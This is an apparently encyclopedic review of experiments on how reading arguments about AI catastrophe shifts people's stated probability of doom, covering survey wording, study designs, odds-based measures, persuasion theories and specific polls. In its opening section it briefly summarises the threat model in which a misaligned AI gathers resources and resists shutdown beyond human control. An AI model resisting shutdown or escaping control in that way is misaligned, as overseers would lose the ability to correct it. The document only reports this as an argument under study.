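# Experiments on how exposure to AI risk arguments changes people's beliefs

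## What the studies ask and how they measure a change of belief

Researchers have shown members of the public arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, or that it will not, and measured how much their beliefs changed. Other researchers have brought together forecasters and specialists who disagree about the danger and had them exchange arguments for weeks or months. In the main poll of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, roughly a third of about 500 American participants gave a different probability of disaster after reading a single short argument. Yet people who have argued the question for months, with time to check sources and answer objections, have mostly ended with beliefs close to those they started with.

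In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised the worry that a skilled arguer can convince a layperson of almost anything, so most people would be unwise to accept every argument they cannot refute. If he is right, the quick shifts in belief are hard to interpret, because changing readers' minds is poor evidence that a text is sound. One has to look at how far their beliefs moved and in which direction.

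The argument for catastrophe starts roughly from the premise that companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most tasks, and may succeed. Developers train these systems instead of programming their behaviour directly, so they cannot be sure what goals a system ends up with. A capable system whose goals differ from ours would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal, and people might be unable to stop it. In other versions, ordinary human processes become uncontrollable, for instance because AI gives people catastrophic tools or speeds events up too much. Critics reply that such systems are far off, that developers will find and fix the faults of weaker systems first, or that a clever program still depends on people and machinery. Another reply is that language models may be able to understand human goals well because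 they learn from human writing. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin raised this last point with Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at a public event in March 2026. They surveyed the audience and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

### The wording of the question

Most of the studies ask for some version of p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss. The term has no agreed threshold, and its meaning can change within a single paper. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group gave an estimate of 0.1% and a concerned group gave 25%. It describes the quantity once as the chance of an existential catastrophe and a few pages later as the chance of extinction by 2100. An existential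 catastrophe usually also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so it must be at least as probable as extinction alone.

AI Impacts asked people to suppose that "humanity develops very advanced AI technology" and to say how likely it was that this "causes humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". The question sets no end date, so someone who expects disaster in three centuries can give a high probability here and a very low one if asked about disaster by 2100. Because the question supposes that the technology is developed, answers also don't account for the chance that nobody ever builds it.

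Kestin and Soares asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", again with no date, and told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A person who expects governments to step in could consistently answer 60% with that assumption and 10% without it. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which didn't include the assumption. The median answer was 5% among 1,321 researchers and about 50% in the Harvard audience before the talk. Kestin and Soares list several possible reasons for the difference: the kind of person who attends such an event, the added assumption, the use of ranges in place of typed numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. The data don't show how much each one contributed. Comparing estimates from different studies is therefore a poor way to tell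 which group is more worried. A shift within one study is more reliable because the same people answer the same question twice.

A single probability also leaves out how much a person thinks she knows. Lohn proposes splitting an estimate into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An answer of 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which is the view of someone with no doubts about the odds. It could also stand for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which is the view of someone with very little evidence that happens to divide one to three. One would expect the second person to change her answer much more easily than the first. Kestin and Soares roughly captured this difference by also asking people how confident they were in their answer, on a scale from pure guess to firm and unchangeable view.

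### Study designs

In a *before-after survey*, the same people answer the same question before and after exposure, and there is no unexposed group. Comparing each person's two answers rules out differences between people as the cause of a shift, but leaves several possible causes other than the exposure.

Answers can change because of a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher wants and respond accordingly. Someone who has just read a page on how AI might kill everyone, and is then asked for their p(doom) again, can easily work out which answer would count as a success. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt this kind of social pressure, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove.

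Random movement is another problem. Someone with no exact figure in mind may say 10% and, five minutes later, 15%, without having changed their mind. Over many people, these changes mostly cancel out in the average, but not near the ends of the scale, since someone who says 1% can move much further up than down. AI Impacts guarded against both problems with a control argument. It introduced one text in the same way as the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Movement after reading that text gives some idea of how much people's answers change without a relevant argument.

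Self-selection limits how far a shift in belief generalizes to other people. About 180 people chose to attend an evening talk at Harvard about AI and extinction, and 89 of them answered both surveys. The same talk might have no effect on a random sample of Americans, or a larger effect, since the Harvard audience's answers had less room to rise.

A *randomised experiment* assigns people by chance to different messages or to none, and compares the groups. Chance makes the groups alike on average, so news events, second thoughts and random slips affect all of them equally, and a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the message. This is the only one of the designs that can establish cause with any confidence. Random assignment alone does not remove demand effects, because only the people who read the alarming text can guess that the researcher hopes for alarm. Giving the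 comparison group a control argument is therefore better than giving them nothing to read. Random assignment also does not make the participants typical of the public or show whether the effect lasts beyond the week.

In a *long structured exchange*, people who disagree spend weeks or months reading and answering one another. Participants have often included specialists who are worried about AI and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. If the two sides still disagree at the end, it is hard to blame haste or unfamiliarity with the other side's case. But the groups are small, the organisers choose participants for their views or their record, and there is usually no control group. Specialists may also have built their careers around one answer. A failure to converge could therefore mean that the arguments are weak, that the participants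 are stubborn, or that the available evidence doesn't settle much.

In a *repeated survey of the same people*, researchers ask the questions again after weeks, months or years. The results can show whether a change of belief lasts or fades, and whether the people who changed their beliefs were those who started out unsure. They cannot show what caused a change unless the researchers also used random assignment at the start. Participants also drop out between rounds.

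Most of the trends in the news rest on weaker evidence, because each poll draws a new sample. The polling company YouGov reports in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* that 42% of American liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% are now, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Many liberals may have changed their minds, but some worried people may also have started calling themselves liberals. Researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly to tell how much each contributed.

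### Measures of change

The most common measure is the mean shift in percentage points, which is the average answer after exposure minus the average answer before. It is easy to interpret but sensitive to a few large jumps. One reader who goes from 10% to 90% adds as much to the average as eighty readers who each go up by one point.

Counting the share of people who move up and the share who move down avoids this problem, but it treats a tiny change the same as a complete change of mind. Both shares are needed because either one alone can be quite misleading. In the AI Impacts poll, 20% of readers became more worried and 15% became less worried, so the downward moves offset most of the upward ones.

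Other studies use a rating scale, such as one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and report the change in points. A point has no fixed meaning, since the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Scales also can't show an increase among people who already chose the highest answer. Before the Harvard talk, 73% of the 89 respondents already strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

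Odds are less familiar but often more informative for small probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 1% to odds of 1 to 99. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while a rise from 50% to 51%, also one percentage point, raises them by about 4%.

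| Before | After | Change in points | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 49 | 2.02 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.04 |
| 2.5% | 12.5% | 10 | 1 to 39 | 1 to 7 | 5.57 |
| 50% | 70% | 20 | 1 to 1 | 2.33 to 1 | 2.33 |

The last two rows show how this affects real data. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges as answers and scored each answer as the midpoint of its range. Moving from the lowest range to the next counts as a change of 10 points, while moving up one range from the middle counts as 20. Measured in odds, however, the move from the lowest range is by far the larger change in belief.

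Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a reason beyond convenience to prefer odds. Under the rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a fixed factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Two readers who give an argument the same weight should therefore multiply their odds by the same amount, whatever they believed before. An argument that doubles the odds takes a sceptic from 1% to about 2% and an undecided reader from 50% to about 67%. If a study instead found that both moved up by five points, they would look equally persuaded in points, but the sceptic would have multiplied her odds more than sixfold and the undecided reader by only about 1.2. Odds break down for people who answer 0% or 100%, as many do in surveys of the public.

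### How worried the public already is

The newest polls give widely varying answers, and much of the variation plausibly comes from differences in the questions. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how concerned they were, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 18% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 22% not very concerned and 16% not at all concerned, while another 18% were not sure. In a separate survey earlier that year, YouGov asked the same about "a technology", without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race also fears that some technology will, so at least as many people should have been concerned when asked the broader question. Slightly fewer were, but sampling error could explain the gap.

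Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Part of the gap between this total of 73% and YouGov's 45% in April may be a rise in alarm, since the Quinnipiac poll followed a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents. But Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end". Quinnipiac also had few respondents with no opinion, about 2%, though leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents would raise its April figure only to about 54%.

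Another weakness of questions about concern is that an outcome may worry a person greatly because it would be so bad, even if she thinks it unlikely. Polls that ask about likelihood avoid this. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. A Public First poll for Politico on 13 to 15 September asked how large the risk is that AI destroys humanity. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that 17% considered destruction almost certain, 46% called the risk large or moderate, 15% called it small and 7% saw none. A person whose p(doom) is only 1% could still say there is "some risk".

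People who worry about AI do not all have the same danger in mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose, however, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Concern also differs by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes an Economist poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

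These levels affect how to interpret the experiments. A participant in late 2026 has probably already encountered some version of the argument, so a text may fail to change her belief because it is unpersuasive or because she already knows what it says. Even if she says she is worried, she may consider other issues more important. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct but did not name it.

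## Three accounts of how arguments change beliefs

Most research on persuasion concerns older disputes, such as taxes, gun control and the death penalty. Three accounts from that research lead to different predictions about how people respond to arguments about AI risk. Bayesian updating describes how an ideal reasoner would revise a probability. Parallel persuasion is a pattern from survey experiments, in which people move slightly toward whatever they have just read, regardless of their starting views. Motivated reasoning is the idea that people defend conclusions they already favour, and some versions imply that a contrary argument makes them more stubborn. All three accounts assume that people already hold a belief, which may not be true of respondents who make up an answer on the spot.

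### Bayesian updating

Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by its strength, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Evidence of strength 1 is worthless, and evidence with a strength below 1 counts against the claim.

Suppose an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has strength 2, so it doubles a reader's odds. A reader who starts at 1% moves to about 2%. A reader who starts at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, which become 2 to 3, or 40%. Both gave the argument the same weight, but the gap between them grew from 24 points to 38, so a widening gap doesn't prove bias. The gap narrows with enough evidence. Ten independent arguments of strength 2 would multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring the two readers to about 91% and 99.7%.

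The strength of an argument is harder to estimate than the strength of a medical test, because the reader has to judge how likely someone would be to produce an argument this good if AI were safe. If skilled writers can argue this well for almost any conclusion, as Scott Alexander worried, the argument's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the reader should hardly change her belief.

People can also disagree about an argument's strength. The political scientist Alexander Coppock gives an example in a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019). He imagines climate sceptics who put the chance that climate change is real at 1%. They think scientists would report warming with probability 99% if it is real and 98% if it isn't. For them, a report of warming has a strength of only 1.01 (99/98), and it raises their belief from 1% to 1.01%. Bayes' rule even allows someone to treat a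 good argument for a claim as evidence against it, so no measured shift on its own could refute the theory. A testable prediction requires a further assumption, and the natural one is that readers roughly agree on how strong an argument is.

On that assumption, someone who already knows an argument should not move when she hears it again. She has already multiplied her odds by 2. Since she knew that the argument existed, meeting it a second time is about as likely whether or not AI is dangerous, so the repetition has a strength of 1. If she doubled her odds at every reading, five readings would take her from 1% to 24% without any new information. A repetition should count only if it brings something new, such as a detail she had forgotten or the news that someone she respects finds the argument convincing. Newcomers should therefore move more than informed readers. David Broockman, who studies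 political persuasion, made a similar point to The Ringer: it is easier to persuade people about things they know less about. (An ideal reasoner would not move even once on an argument that contained no new facts, because she would already have worked out what follows from the facts she has. Real people have not.)

A reader's confidence in their old estimate also matters. In a version of the model common in political science, the new estimate is an average of the old estimate and the evidence, with more weight on whichever is more precise. A reader who is unsure of their 25% estimate should then move further than one who is confident in it. Real people may move less than either calculation implies. In a series of 1960s experiments, participants saw balls drawn from an urn and judged whether most of the balls in it were blue or red. As Coppock recounts, they consistently revised their estimates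 too little.

Under strict conditions, ideal reasoners should also reach agreement by comparing estimates. Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians cannot disagree about a probability if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). Two people have identical priors if they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge of their estimates means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

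Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Ann sees evidence of strength 4 and rises to 31%. Ben sees independent evidence of strength 1/3 and falls to 4%. When they compare estimates, each can work out from the shared starting point how strong the other's evidence was. Multiplying 1/9 by 4 and by 1/3 gives odds of 4 to 27, so both should settle on 13%, which they can do without hearing each other's reasons.

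Bostrom and colleagues note some scepticism about how far the theorem applies to real disagreements. Identical priors are the most doubtful condition, and it can also be hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) goes further and argues that people who evaluate the same evidence without bias can become more opposed after seeing it, when some of them have background information that changes how they interpret it. A disagreement that survives a long exchange shows that at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed, but not which one.

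### Parallel persuasion

Coppock's own theory is that people move in the direction of persuasive information by a small amount, and by about the same amount whatever group they belong to. The theory describes what people do, and he acknowledges that his experiments cannot reveal what happens in their heads. A later draft of the book, Coppock (2021), draws on 23 survey experiments, some his own and some reruns or reanalyses of other researchers' work. In the standard design, participants first answer questions about their background and often about their views on the issue. Researchers then randomly assign them to receive a persuasive message, a neutral one or none, and everyone gives an opinion afterwards. Since the researchers know each person's party or earlier view, they can measure the message's effect on each camp separately.

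One experiment tested a newspaper column of about 1,000 words in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. The participants were 860 people from an online job site and 518 policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. On a seven-point scale, the column raised support for a flat tax by 1.13 points among the online Republicans and 0.54 among the online Democrats. Among the professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats.

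Neither party moved away from Paul's position, but "parallel" describes these results only loosely. The online Republicans moved twice as far as the online Democrats, and the standard errors imply that so large a difference would rarely arise by chance. Republicans already favoured the flat tax more, so the column widened the gap. Coppock concedes that the strong form of his hypothesis, with identical effects for everyone, is false. He defends a weak form, in which information does not move one group towards a position and another away from it, and argues that differences in the size of the effect between groups rarely matter politically.

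By his account, an opinion column, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically moves people by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Within ten days, the effect shrinks to between a third and a half of its original size. He thinks we should expect small effects, because otherwise people would change their minds with each new advertisement.

Later work by other researchers fits this fairly well. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration in one experiment and on teachers' political views in the classroom in another. Each experiment had over 1,800 participants. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points. Tailoring the message to the reader, or replacing it with a six-turn conversation, made no clear difference. The experiments date from May 2024,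 so they are weak evidence about what newer models can do.

Political camps also appear to differ little in how they respond to evidence. Psychologists who disagreed about whether conservatives or extremists are more rigid designed two studies together, with a total of 6,181 participants. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), they report that conservatives updated their beliefs slightly less than liberals, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and that extremism also had very small effects.

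Whether two shifts count as parallel depends on the scale. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage rose by 28 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, but the Republican increase was larger relative to where each party began. Coppock says that it isn't obvious which increase is "bigger". The choice of scale may not matter much for opinions near the middle, but it matters a great deal for p(doom), because many people start near 1%. Equal shifts in points are then very unequal shifts in odds, whereas Bayesians who agree about an argument's strength would all change their odds by the same factor. Questions about AI catastrophe can therefore help distinguish two accounts that are hard to tell apart on tax policy.

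In 2023 five political scientists discussed the book in an online chat, published as *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). Coppock did not take part, but the drafts contain answers to several of the objections.

John Sides and Eunji Kim doubted that the theory covers much of real politics, where most messages come with group cues, or information about which side supports what. Sides pointed to the many issues on which the parties have drifted apart. Coppock leaves group cues out of his theory and accepts that they can push the parties in opposite directions. He adds that long-run trends cannot show how people respond to an argument, because the parties may have heard different messages and because people also change parties. For example, Democrats and Republicans held almost the same views on abortion in the 1970s and have since moved apart, but some of that may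 be because people switched parties. His answer preserves the finding but limits it to messages without group cues. If Americans come to see fear of AI as one party's position, even a neutral text may start to work as a cue.

Diana Mutz asked how the theory could offer any hope of consensus, since people who shift in the same direction by similar amounts remain as far apart as before. The drafts don't really answer this. Coppock claims only that people on the other side can be persuaded a little and that arguing with them is worthwhile. Mutz also observed that some participants may already know the information, in which case the average shift understates the effect on those who don't, and that researchers rarely check whether participants believed what they read.

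Jamie Druckman objected that Coppock had shown an absence of backfire but not of motivated reasoning, because Coppock had neither measured nor manipulated people's motives. Andrew Little thought that motivated reasoning would usually weaken the effect of information without reversing it, and that it might explain why the two sides fail to converge. If Little is right, much of the evidence against backfire does not rule out motivated reasoning.

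### Motivated reasoning and backfire

Psychologists who study motivated reasoning distinguish the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. When people mainly want a particular conclusion, they look for faults in evidence against it and easily accept evidence for it. In the best-known experiment on the subject, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two purported studies, one suggesting that executions deter crime and one suggesting that they don't. Both groups found the study that supported their own view more convincing, and reported becoming surer of that view.

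The experiment had two weaknesses. All participants saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarisation on capital punishment in such reports. But Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that real shifts from a moderate to an extreme view were rare. Some of what looked like polarisation came from neutral people settling on a moderate opinion.

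*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) repeated the 1979 experiment with nearly 700 people and assigned the evidence at random. Some participants saw two studies in favour of deterrence, some saw two against, and others saw mixed or inconclusive pairs. Compared with two studies against, two studies in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty moved by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. A p(doom) is more like belief in deterrence than support for the death penalty, because it concerns what will happen rather than what should happen.

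Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction the information supported, but only 11 were statistically significant, and most of the gun control effects were close to zero. They acknowledge that a few people could have moved in the opposite direction without this showing in the averages.

Another apparent case of polarisation may have come from what people chose to read. In a 2006 study, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had participants pick arguments about gun control from sources such as the National Rifle Association and Citizens Against Handguns, and reported that the participants' views became more extreme. Coppock replies that people mostly picked arguments from their own side, so they may have moved toward what they read. Someone who reads one essay on AI risk and then looks for rebuttals could likewise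 move toward the rebuttals.

The term "backfire effect" became widely known through a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. Wood and Porter (2019) tested the idea in five experiments in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. Guess and Coppock, citing an earlier version of that work, count 36 variations on the original design, only one of which backfired. Nyhan (2021) writes in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general his finding was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

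These experiments may have missed backfire because they rarely challenged the views people care about most. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked participants for their positions on the issues that mattered most to them and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against those positions. Mild arguments made people less certain, but vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme, as one of the researchers recounts in *The Fairest Test*. Backfire therefore seems to occur only under unusual conditions. An ordinary essay on AI risk is unlikely to meet them, though a hostile public debate might.

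Disagreement can also grow when nobody offers an argument. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) ran an experiment with 12,960 Americans that drew attention to an economic or cultural conflict without giving any news about it. Disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8 to 35%.

Evidence supports much of the rest of the theory. Coppock accepts that people rate contrary evidence as weaker, argue against it more and seek out evidence they like, but he denies that this requires any wish to protect a belief. He imagines climate sceptics who think that only 5% of studies are good, and that a good study has a 1% chance of finding warming and a bad one a 95% chance. By Bayes' rule, they should give a study that finds warming about a 0.05% chance of being good, and a study that finds warming is a hoax about a 51% chance. Someone who is confident that AI catastrophe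 is nonsense could dismiss an essay about it in the same way. Whatever its cause, this difference in ratings can stop two opposing groups from converging, as Edwards (1996) points out. But participants in Coppock's experiments often moved toward arguments they disliked, so a low rating does not mean that a text had no effect.

### Predictions

Many results will fit more than one account. A small shift toward the argument fits all three. A failure to converge after months of discussion fits parallel persuasion, motivated reasoning, and Bayesian updating by people with different priors. Comparing sceptics with believers who read the same text, or newcomers with people who already know the argument, is more informative.

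The accounts also differ on how long a shift should last. A Bayesian has no reason to return to her old estimate until she learns something new. Motivated reasoning doesn't predict a specific duration, but if people later look for material that supports what they want to believe, an unwelcome shift should fade sooner than a welcome one. The Bayesian column below assumes that readers agree about how strong an argument is.

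| | Bayesian updating | Parallel persuasion | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Same multiple of the odds for all newcomers; no shift for people who know the argument | About five points, similar in every camp | Small or zero when the conclusion is unwelcome |
| Direction | Toward the argument | Toward the argument in every camp | Usually toward it; away from it if it attacks a core belief harshly |
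| Durability | Lasts until new evidence arrives | Shrinks within days, but part remains | Unwelcome shifts fade sooner |
| Long exchange | Estimates converge if people share priors | Both sides move and the gap remains | The gap remains or grows |

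## Surveys taken before and after reading one argument

The simplest way to test these predictions is to survey people before and after they read one argument. The studies that have done this are small, and they report average shifts of about 1 to 11 percentage points. Much of that variation probably comes from differences in what people read and how the researchers asked about their beliefs.

### The AI Impacts polls

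Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran the polls for AI Impacts after writing up a list of arguments that AI is dangerous. They wanted to know whether the arguments they found weak would also fail to persuade the public. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Each participant gave a p(doom), read one of eleven texts, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a p(doom) again.

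Ten of the texts argued that AI is dangerous, and the eleventh was the control argument about music production. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, summarizes each of the ten in a few lines. According to the "second species" argument, humans dominate other animals because they are better at thinking and coordinating, so an AI "species" with greater abilities would come to dominate humans. According to the "catastrophic tools" argument, AI could cause a catastrophe without having goals of its own, by speeding up the development of dangerous technologies and making them available to more people.

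Estimates of p(doom) averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. After reading a text in the main round, 65% of participants repeated their first answer, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. Across the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. For someone who starts at 24%, an increase of that size multiplies the odds by about 1.07. The increase is well below the five points that Coppock considers typical of persuasive messages.

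Even the direction of this shift is uncertain. If the texts had no effect and people changed their answers at random, each person who moved would be as likely to go up as down. A sign test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. In a sample of 500, the percentages correspond to 100 people who moved up and 75 who moved down. By chance, an average of 87.5 of these 175 people would move up, with a standard deviation of √175/2, or about 6.6. The actual number is 12.5 higher, so *z* = 12.5/6.6, or about 1.9. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The test may also make the arguments look more persuasive than they are, because people who start at or near 0% have little room to move down.

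In the first round, Grace and Young printed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If each of the 28 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time (*z* ≈ 2.6). When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average.

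The counterarguments probably made a difference, but confirming it would take a randomised experiment. This comparison is between rounds, which had different participants and may have differed in other ways. For example, people change their answers more often when they use a slider, but a noisier answer format should increase movement in both directions. Among people who saw counterarguments, 53% moved down, compared with 15% in the main round, while about 18% moved up, nearly the same share as in the main round.

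Surprisingly, the objections did more than cancel the argument, and people ended up less worried than before they had read anything. One possible reason is that the objections came last and had no reply. The second species argument, for instance, was followed by the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly come to dominate them. Or some readers may have expected a stronger case for catastrophe. For them, a short argument with visible holes is evidence against the claim, and an ideal Bayesian would also lower her estimate. One commenter on the results suggested following each objection with a response. This would help show whether people simply move toward whatever they read last.

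The three arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. One was the catastrophic tools argument. In another, AI gives some people the power to bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic, and in the third, events move too fast for humans to control. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including the second species argument, came next. Three others ranked below those: that developers don't understand how AI systems work, that AI will intensify harmful competition, and that large impacts generally bring large risks. The argument from expert opinion ranked last.

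Each text had only about 45 readers, of whom about 16 would have changed their answer. Chance could easily turn 10 increases and 6 decreases into the reverse, so the exact order of the texts means little. The broad order may be more informative, because the four texts that Grace and Young had considered weakest, including the control argument, all finished in the bottom five. If they picked those four before seeing the results, a random order would have put them all there only about 1.5% of the time. Readers may therefore have responded a little to the quality of the arguments, even though the average shift was tiny.

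### Ratings of how compelling an argument is

The control argument ranked third from the bottom in how much it raised people's estimates, but third from the top in how compelling people found it. On average, people rated every text between 2 and 3 out of 5. AI Impacts called the result "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise.

That reading may be too pessimistic. Someone who agreed with the control text about music could reasonably call it compelling without seeing it as a reason to fear extinction. People may have rated how well a text supported its own claim rather than how much it should change their p(doom). Other answers are harder to explain, such as those of one participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

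Researchers who test messages before a campaign have disagreed about whether such ratings identify the most persuasive message. Some have inferred that they do, because people who rate a message highly also tend to be more affected by it. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that this doesn't follow. Suppose one text gets an average rating of 4 and raises p(doom) by one point, while another gets a 3 and raises it by three points. Among the readers of each text, those who gave higher ratings might still have changed their estimates more. The ratings would then predict which readers of a text were most affected, but the higher-rated text would be the less persuasive one.

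*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007) is more favourable to using ratings, particularly where actual persuasion is hard or impossible to measure, though it also raises the possibility of bias. That defence hardly applies to a short survey about AI risk, since asking for p(doom) twice takes almost no effort. The AI Impacts ratings were only loosely related to the shifts in belief, so someone who chose an argument by its rating could easily have chosen an unpersuasive one.

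### News articles and videos

Full-length articles and videos have produced larger shifts. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports the results of ten surveys of 50 people each, run in December 2022 by the Existential Risk Observatory, which aims to raise public awareness of the danger. The Observatory recruited American and Dutch residents through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. Each group read one article or watched one video. The three videos were one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a warning from Elon Musk and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's fears. The seven articles came from CNBC, Salon, Vox, The Washington Post and the Dutch newspapers AD and Trouw.

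Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This increase of 6.8 percentage points is about five times the AI Impacts shift. For a reader who starts at the average, it multiplies the odds of extinction by about 1.6.

For its other measure, the Observatory asked people, without mentioning AI, to rank the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. It counted someone as more aware if they ranked AI higher after exposure or mentioned it for the first time. On average 40% did, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Before exposure, the question is a good test of whether AI comes to mind unprompted, but it is a much weaker test afterwards because anyone who has just watched a video about AI causing human extinction is likely to think of AI, whether or not they find the idea plausible.

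Neither measure had a control argument or an unexposed group, so the 6.8 points include any demand effect. The published method counted every rise in a person's estimate as an effect, however small, and every fall as no effect. Vasco Grilo objected to this in a comment and proposed using the average change. Otto replied that the full paper also covers that. Applied to the AI Impacts main round, the Observatory's rule would have counted the argument as having an effect on 20% of readers and no effect on the 15% whose estimates fell.

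On average, videos had an effect 4.8 points larger than articles did, but there were only three videos. The CNN segment was especially effective, which one reader of the study attributed to Hawking's reputation. Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable effects, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. Each item combines an argument with a speaker, an outlet and a format, so the surveys can't show which of these changed people's beliefs.

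In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 new American participants. It added a question about how concerned people were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Average rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing experiments | 9 | 1.5 |
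| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist, on stopping AI going rogue | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video, on the White House response | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article, on a warning from an AI "godfather" | 4 | 0.9 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | 4 | 1.3 |

The items' relative effects differed between the two measures. The Fox News video raised estimates about as much as The Economist's article but raised concern only half as much. The Observatory suggests that a few people with very large increases may explain the video's average, because its median rose much less. It also reports that items from trusted outlets tended to have larger effects. Over 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the outlets also published different arguments, so trust may not explain the larger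 effects.

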